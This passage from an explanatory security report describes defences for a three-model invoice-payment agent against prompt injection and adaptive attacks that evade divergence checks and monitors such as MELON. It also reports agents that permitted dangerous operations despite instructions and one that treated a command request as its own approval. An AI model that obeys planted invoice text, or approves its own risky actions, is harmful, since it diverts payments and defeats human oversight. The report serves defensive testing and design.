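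A fixed set of attacks is usually small, and designers may build their defence around the examples in it. Success then shows only that the defence stops those examples. Nasr and colleagues add that even a strong adaptive test can't prove a defence robust, because it can show only that the attacks tried didn't break it.

One of the 12 defences, MELON, also works by comparison. It runs a model twice, the second time with a harmless task replacing the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. A divergence check raises an alarm on disagreement instead, and none of the 12 defences was a panel of different vendors' models, so these percentages don't apply to a divergence check on such a panel. They do show that an attacker can search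 for texts that satisfy a comparison rule.

Fixed attack sets may especially overstate how well a divergence check works. People mostly collect attacks by breaking one model at a time, and many of these attacks fail on other models. When the tester sends them to a panel, they compromise one or two members, the proposals differ, and the check catches nearly every attack. Such a collection might produce the 45 catches out of 45 in the invented example. An attacker trying to make all three models agree would write different attacks.

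### Letting the tester adapt

AutoPI, a testing tool released in November 2026, is an example of how researchers now test a single agent against an adaptive attacker (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It starts from a catalogue of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones. For each scenario, a language model writes an attack using each of the narrower techniques. The same model then reads the transcripts of failed attempts, diagnoses why they failed and rewrites the attacks. AutoPI has access to the user's task and the attacker's goal, but not to the target's internals.

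They ran several versions on up to 949 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

| Method | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's fixed text | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| One attack for each narrow technique | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| The same, then reworking the failures | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
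| Reworking only the fixed text | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

An attacker trained with the method from *Climbing the Hill* broke 84.1% of scenarios, the most of the three adaptive methods, but used only 21 techniques, the fewest of the three. Over 99% of its successes shared one technique, so a company that learned to block that technique might wrongly think it had solved the problem.

Variety matters even more for a panel, because the models may resist different techniques and a silent compromise usually requires a technique that works on all of them. A test that omits that technique can find zero silent compromises, however many attempts it includes. In an example Damianakis and Psounis give from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one kind of technique, so the general search had missed some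 successful attacks of that kind.

Attacks succeed less often against stronger targets. On Claude Haiku 5.5, no adaptive attacker broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios (6.2%), while the fixed text broke 4. With so few successes, differences between attackers may be due to chance.

To use such a tool on a panel, the tester has to change the tool's goal so that an attempt counts as a success only if the planted change gets through without raising an alarm. A tool built to compromise any one model will keep finding attacks that the check catches. The tester could also give the tool feedback on which models resisted, which speeds up the search but provides information that a thief wouldn't have.

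Replaying attacks that worked without the check is not enough, because it can miss attacks adapted to the check. Damianakis and Psounis took AutoPI attacks that had worked on undefended agents and replayed them against three defences that restrict what an agent can do. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because AutoPI did not adapt its attacks to the defences.

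Evaluators should report how many attempts they allowed the attacker, because success rates rise with more tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn, compared with 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

More attempts don't make up for a weak attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an existing attack program broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and changing its number of turns didn't seem to help. A different adaptive program broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. Using several attackers is better. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks by combining three attacking models as with the best one alone. Tests should also include human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded in 69%,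 while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The tester should adapt in the other groups as well, for example by looking for the most harmful change that stays below the threshold or for a field that the check ignores. When the company fixes a weakness, the tester has to search again, because the old attacks were not adapted to the changed system.

### Errors in the test itself

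Running each test case once isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same case even at temperature zero. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always choose the likeliest next token. Jing gave three models 150 cases five times each at temperature zero, and the five decisions on a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. The texts became identical only when the server used software whose results don't depend on how it groups requests, which a customer of a closed model can't arrange.

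If an attack silently compromises the panel in 30% of runs, a tester who tries it once has a 70% chance of missing it, and a tester who tries it in five independent runs has a 17% chance. The tester should report both the average success rate per run and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once, because a thief who can send another invoice needs only one success.

A model used as a judge adds its own variation to the results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that measured jailbreak success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the judge had to call a response harmful ten times in a row instead of once. The drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge, not the attacks. Checking for a payment to the marker account avoids this problem.

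Model versions can also change during a test, as Opus did during Yang's study. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between two test groups could be a difference between two versions.

The difference between versions can be large. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, counting referrals to a human as catches. The older version also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one. The two runs differed in some other ways, but Yang attributes most of the gap in misses to the version. The tester should log the version behind every response and repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its model, which could happen often with a panel of three.

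The last source of error is how the test counts a decision to "send to a human". In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, and changing how they were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Jing's headline results count a request for approval as if the action had gone ahead, because the agent might approve its own request.

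A divergence check refers every alarm to a clerk, so the clerk's decisions affect all the results. Suppose that, in the group with changes below the threshold, the clerk reviews the 108 held payments and releases 18 by mistake. The share of attacks stopped falls from 90% to 75%, and the share of attempts that get past both the check and the clerk rises from 4% to 10%. The silent-compromise rate stays at 4% because the check raised an alarm for those 18. A company that hasn't tested its clerks should report the 90% as the share of successful attacks held for review, not the share stopped.

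## Adding protections for what the comparison misses

A clerk who reviews only alarms won't see a malicious payment if all three proposals match. Stopping such payments requires protections that work without a mismatch, and the right protection depends on why the proposals match.

| Why the outputs agree | Change that could break the agreement | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
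| One injection works on every model | give the models different documents, or test each document alone | more model calls and more honest disagreements | an attacker who controls several documents |
| The models share corrupted context | sign the instructions, label the sources, check key facts against a separate record | slower changes and more work for staff | an insider, or a false entry in the record |
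| One component handles every answer | connect to each vendor separately | more software to maintain | a library that all the connections use |
| The change is too small to register | compare exact fields and outgoing requests | more false alarms | anything outside the compared fields |

### Changing what each model reads

To guard against a universal injection, the company could give the invoice to models A and B, and give model C only the purchase order and the contract. If text planted in the invoice makes A and B propose paying €42,000, C still proposes €4,200 and the check holds the payment.

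C can't confirm the invoice date, though, and its output will differ, even without an attack, whenever a supplier delivers half an order or raises a price. The documents must also have separate origins. If the company's software drafted the purchase order from the supplier's email, whoever wrote the email controls what all three models read.

A system can also keep the documents apart inside a single task. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, present a method called RobustRAG for questions that a model answers from retrieved passages. It splits *k* passages into groups of *ω*, which gives

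*m* = ⌈*k*/*ω*⌉

groups, and the model answers the question from each group separately. One version then counts the keywords in the *m* answers, at most once per answer, and writes the final answer from the common ones. A false passage can spoil the answer from its own group, but it can't affect what the model reads in the others.

This limit lets researchers prove guarantees that cover every attack, including those nobody has tried. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and an ordinary system answered 69%. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever the malicious passages contained, even if the attacker knew the whole defence. They mostly studied one malicious passage among ten, with models that are now old.

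Suppose the company applies this to the supplier's 80-page file, split into eight groups of ten pages. Five groups contain an old invoice with account 10482736, two mention no account, and one contains the unsigned letter with 20559314. The answers now show a conflict that the summary had hidden. The company should hold the payment rather than accept the more common number, because a supplier that had changed banks would produce the same five-to-one split.

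The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones. If a new supplier has only one old invoice on file, a single forged letter creates a tie. Xiang and colleagues choose not to settle such conflicts by date, because an attacker can forge dates. The summarising model in the earlier example went wrong by relying on the later date. Reading in groups takes eight model calls instead of one, and it misses any answer that depends on combining pages from different groups.

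### Running the agent again without its task

MELON, as described earlier, runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and treats a matching tool call as a warning. It rests on a simple observation about an agent that has fallen for an injection, which is that its next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, write this as

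*P*(action | task, documents) ≈ *P*(action | documents)

In normal work the two probabilities are far apart, because the agent has no reason to take the action without the task.

MELON gives the second run a replacement task that needs no tools, because with no task the model tended to invent tool calls by imitating what it saw. The second run often reaches the attacker's action sooner, since it has no other work to do first, so MELON stores that run's calls and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. MELON ignores the written replies because they can differ even when both runs obey the attacker.

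On AgentDojo, a version of MELON with extra defensive wording in the prompt cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32% of runs, each with one task and one planted instruction, while completing 68.72% of users' tasks. The low success rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt, since the adaptive attacks described earlier usually got past MELON. Google's auditing tool, described in *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), also exposed hidden injections in agents that MELON was defending.

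MELON is useful for a panel because it tests each model against itself, so it may reveal an injection that works on all three. However, it needs roughly twice as many model calls. Invoices could also cause false alarms, because a legitimate invoice is also a request for payment, and a model with a payment tool and no task might try to pay it. MELON will probably miss the unsigned letter, which contains no instruction for the model to follow in the second run.

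### Protecting the context that every model trusts

An altered payment rule in the system prompt defeats all of these methods, because they treat that prompt as genuine. A digital signature can reveal the alteration. When staff approve a prompt, software computes a code from the prompt's exact text and a secret key. Before each request, the system checks the code against the prompt it is about to send, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The same method works for tool descriptions, where it would reveal changes a publisher makes after the company has approved the tool.

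The key must be stored where the attacker can't reach it. At McKinsey, signatures would have exposed a change to the prompts only if the key and the checking software were outside the database that held the prompts. Jing used a related safeguard, storing fingerprints of the command-checking code and its 17-rule policy outside the area the agent can write to.

A signature shows who approved a text and that nobody has changed it since, but an employee who is entitled to sign can still approve a text that is wrong or malicious. The company should therefore require two people to approve any change to the payment rules, although this will make urgent corrections slower.

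Summaries need a different protection, because software writes a new one each time and no person approves it. Labels such as "unverified" help only if they survive, and Hu found that models often drop them. Software should therefore store the label separately from the text and apply a fixed rule, that any output is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing that went into it:

trust(output) = min(trust of each input)

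This is the central rule of *information-flow control*, a long-established method for tracking how data moves through a program. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) applies it to systems built on language models. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the system to append a file of outside medical studies to a hospital's own notes. The notes are trusted but the studies are not, so the combined file counts as untrusted, even though the user created it and no model has read it yet.

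Applying the rule to the supplier's file would make almost every summary untrusted, and staff soon ignore a warning that appears on everything. Labeling each field is more useful. The summary would then record that account 20559314 came from an unsigned letter on page 61, and ordinary code would hold any payment whose account number has such a source. Leaving that decision to a model would be risky, because the monitors in Hu's study did not reliably act on such labels.

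The strongest check on a decisive fact is a record that the suspect document could not have changed. For payments, this is the company's list of supplier accounts, provided that only staff can edit it, and only after phoning the supplier on a number from the original contract. A thief who forges a letterhead will put a false phone number on it. The agent's stored memory doesn't qualify, because the account number stored there may have come from the forged letter. Some banks also compare the payee's name with the account holder's, which gives a second record that the thief can't edit. This won't help if the thief has opened an account in a similar name.

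### Separating the connections and rotating the models

Separate connections to the vendors remove the gateway as a single point of attack. If an attacker controls each connection for 1% of malicious invoices (the figure used earlier for the gateway) and the break-ins are independent, the attacker controls all three connections at once for one malicious invoice in a million. If the three connections use the same library and the flaw is in that library, the attacker controls all three for 1% of malicious invoices.

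Real separation therefore requires different code, machines and passwords for each connection, with the comparison on a fourth machine. The company must also maintain three programs instead of one, and each may have its own flaws. A break-in on one connection is then far less serious, because changing one proposal creates a mismatch. All three connections still receive the invoice text from the same scanner, so the company should keep the original image of the paper invoice for the clerk.

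Rotating the models makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for a particular panel. Suppose the company has six approved models and chooses three at random after each invoice arrives. If a planted text compromises four of the six models and gets the same output from each, four of the 20 possible panels consist entirely of compromised models, so the attack goes undetected 20% of the time. The other 16 panels include both compromised and uncompromised models, so the check raises an alarm.

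If the panel of three were fixed, the attacker could have found a text that worked on just those models and succeeded every time. With rotation, an attacker who sends five such invoices still has a 67% chance of getting at least one through undetected, but will probably set off several alarms. An injection that works on all six models still defeats every panel. The company also has to test six models and keep them up to date, and the 20 possible panels may need different thresholds.

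### Letting a correct minority change the answer

These measures are meant to keep some models uncompromised. Whether that helps depends on how the system combines the models' answers, since a majority vote discards correct answers from a minority of models.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that changing how votes are counted can't solve this. Suppose three of five models answer X and two answer Y. X is right if the attacker controls the two models that answered Y, but Y is right if the attacker controls the three that answered X. A rule that uses only the answers and favours no model or answer in advance must treat both cases alike, so it can't reliably resist both a corrupted minority and a corrupted majority.

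Its alternative lets the models influence one another before they finish. Five models take turns writing one answer, each adding at most 100 tokens to what the others have written. A model can flag an error in the text, and the next model continues from there. The system produces five such answers and takes a vote among them.

The five models in the tests were copies of one open model, and the corrupted copies received a private message favouring a particular wrong answer. The questions covered mathematics, logic and keeping track of objects. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the method was than an ordinary majority vote, averaged over five models and six sets of questions.

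| Corrupted copies, out of five | Message gives confident advice | Message gives a forceful command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

When most of the copies had received the advice, taking turns raised accuracy by 25.1 points on average. The largest gain came from Llama-3.3-70B on a task about objects changing hands. Three corrupted copies reduced the majority vote's accuracy to 0.8%, and taking turns raised accuracy to 89.1%.

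Taking turns has a drawback when the attack uses forceful commands, which are closer to a typical injection. With two corrupted copies out of five, a majority vote usually still gave the right answer, but taking turns let the corrupted copies write part of every answer. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 60.9%. Taking turns is therefore a poor default where a corrupted majority is unlikely, and *The Consensus Trap* recommends keeping the ordinary vote in that case.

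It also fits the invoice system badly because every model that reads a poisoned invoice is exposed to the attack, whereas the uncorrupted copies in the tests had received a clean version of the question. A model can check mathematics by redoing the calculation, but nothing in the invoice shows that an account number is false. The tests covered only questions with checkable answers and corrupting messages that stayed fixed. Taking turns would also remove the independent proposals that a divergence check compares.

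In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found majority voting unsuitable, in their case for choosing among several answers from one model. Voting works when errors are accidental and differ from one another, but an injection pushes most of the answers towards the same wrong one, so the vote selects it. When they sampled five answers from Llama-3.1-8B and took the most common, the final answer still performed the attacker's task for 34% to 45% of poisoned inputs.

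SecInfer changes both how answers are sampled and how one is chosen. It generates each answer under a system prompt drawn at random from a set that encourages different styles of reasoning, which makes it more likely that at least one answer is unaffected by the injection. If the task has a fixed list of possible answers, it discards anything not on the list and picks the most common remaining answer. Otherwise it groups similar answers, and a judge model picks the one that best carries out the user's instruction. In one case it chose the only correct answer when the other four obeyed the attacker.

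SecInfer reduced the attack success rate to zero on the inputs where voting had failed, and six attacks designed against it succeeded at most 6% of the time. But those attacks stopped it from completing many of the users' tasks. SecInfer also took about seven times as long as generating a single answer.

SecInfer checks which answer fits the task, so it fails when the attacker's answer fits too. When the user wanted to know whether a review was positive or negative and the attacker wanted the opposite verdict, attacks succeeded 90% of the time without SecInfer and 79% with it. Payment fraud is the same kind of attack, because the company wants a payment proposal and the thief supplies one with a different account number.

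### Rules, limited privileges and approval

Some controls don't depend on what the models answer or whether they agree. The simplest is a fixed rule on actions, such as paying only accounts on the company's list. Ordinary code enforces the rule after the models make their proposals, so no text in an invoice can override a refusal. This is one reason the failures of Yang's rule layer were more independent of the model judges' failures than the judges' failures were of one another.

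Telling the models to follow the rule gives much weaker protection. Jing instructed three models to require approval before any dangerous operation, and they still permitted 78.1% of those operations. One model treated the request to run a command as approval to run it.

Jing then placed a gate outside the model, with rules for allowing an action, refusing it or asking for approval. Together with a sandbox, the gate reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, counting each attack case as one attempt. Without the sandbox the rate was 30.8%, so the rules account for only part of the reduction. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Jing's cases were mostly computer commands, which can express one action in many ways. Rules should be easier to write for a payment with four fields.

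*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A model that proposes a payment needs to read the invoice, but it doesn't need to send email, fetch web pages, edit the supplier list or hold the bank password. Removing those abilities stops the data theft described in *Silent Egress* whatever the model outputs, though the model's vendor still receives everything in the prompt. The restrictions also make the system less convenient, since staff can no longer use the same agent to answer the supplier's questions.

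Human approval covers the cases that no rule can settle, such as the first payment to a supplier. In Jing's software tests, an early version tied the approval to a description of the action, so somebody could change the action after a person had approved it. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval until Jing made each one valid only once. An approved payment should carry a code computed from the payee, account, amount and date, so that changing any of them cancels the approval.

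The clerk also needs to see information the attacker hasn't filtered: the original document, the account on file and the source of each field. A clerk who sees only the summary and three matching proposals will probably approve the payment, because everything on the screen supports it. Approval becomes a formality when there are too many requests, so it is best to require it only for payments that break a rule.

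### Keeping control away from untrusted data

An agent normally reads a document and then decides what to do next, so the document can influence the decision. Wu and colleagues prevent this by splitting the agent in two. A *planner* chooses the steps but receives only trusted text. An *executor* carries them out and may read anything, and a monitor prevents results from untrusted sources from returning to the planner. They prove that an attacker who controls the documents can't add or change a step, provided that the labels and tools are sound.

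CaMeL (2025) is a well-known design of this kind. One model writes a program for the whole task from the user's request alone. A second model, which can't call tools, then reads the documents and extracts values from them. An interpreter runs the program and applies rules about where each value may go. For an invoice, the program might read the file, extract four fields, look up the supplier and propose a payment. An instruction in the invoice to forward the supplier list to a stranger would have no effect, because the program contains no such step.

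Almost no attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDojo, and it still completed many of the tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes CaMeL look better than it is, because an agent can plan all but 6 of the 97 tasks completely in advance. They built 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more, for example when a shop requires it to log in first. The table gives results for two of the four models they compared. An attempt is one run of a task with one planted instruction.

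| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed without attack | GPT-4o: attack success rate | Claude Sonnet 3.5: tasks completed without attack | Claude Sonnet 3.5: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.1% |

CaMeL also scored 0% on both measures with the other two models. Its perfect security on this benchmark therefore means little, because an agent that can't finish any task gives an attacker little to exploit. Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools at the start and often blocked ones that the agent needed later. Progent updates the permissions during the task, but it struggled with larger sets of tools. DRIFT also begins with a plan and can revise it, which kept the agent more useful but let a few attacks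 through.

These results are a warning for anyone who wants an open-ended assistant, but they are less relevant to invoices. Li and colleagues use paying a bill as an example of a task an agent can plan in advance. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed the human approval that a payment system would use for unusual cases. The planted instructions were a common type that the newest models often resist, so the attack rates can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

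Separating control from data stops the attacker from changing the program's steps, but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker can still change the values used in them. This matters for payments because if the program takes the account number from the invoice, it will pay the attacker. The program has to take that number from the company's own list.

### The invoice system, redesigned

The company can combine some of these protections. This version leaves out MELON, rotation and turn-taking because they add overhead and do little against a false account number.

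1. Software stores the original invoice and labels its contents as unverified. No model summarises the supplier's file.
2. Models A and B read the invoice, while C reads only the purchase order and contract. Each has its own connection and a signed copy of the payment rules, and none can call tools.
3. Code on a separate machine compares the payee and amount from all three models, and the account and date from A and B. It holds the payment if anything differs.
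4. A separate payment service, which alone holds the bank password, checks the proposed account against the supplier list. It refuses any account that isn't there.
5. If the supplier has a new account, a clerk phones the number in the original contract, and a second employee approves the change to the list.
6. Any approval covers one exact payment and works once.

The table shows what happens to attacks that the original panel would have missed.

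| Attack | Layer that stops it | What the attacker would need next |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the invoice makes every model that reads it propose the thief's account | supplier list | a false entry in the list |
| Text in the invoice raises the amount but leaves the account alone | model C, which reads only the purchase order and contract | a matching change to the order or contract |
| An unsigned letter announces a new account | phone call to the supplier | control of the supplier's phone, or an accomplice there |
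| Somebody changes the payment rules in the system prompt | signature | two employees who will sign, and a way past the supplier list |
| Malicious code on one connection rewrites a proposal | comparison with the other proposals | control of the other connections, and a way past the supplier list |
| Altered comparison code always reports a match | supplier list, which the payment service checks itself | control of the payment service |
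| Text in the invoice tells a model to send private data away | the models' lack of tools | a flaw in the software around the model |

The supplier list appears so often because most of these attacks have to put the thief's account number into a payment. The list does nothing against a dishonest supplier who overcharges and takes payment into its own account. Catching that attack depends on C and the purchase order, so a company that gives all three models the same documents to save effort would lose its only protection against it.

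Most of the extra cost is staff time. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a day, 3% of them cause a false alarm that takes three minutes to clear, and 1% name a new account that requires a 15-minute call. Staff would spend an hour and a half a day clearing alarms and two and a half hours on calls. C will add some alarms for part deliveries and changed prices, and the company can measure how many on past invoices before switching the system on.

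The tester from the previous section should then attack the system with one layer switched off at a time. With every layer on, the supplier list would stop an altered payment rule even if the signature check had never worked, so nobody would notice the broken check until the list failed too.
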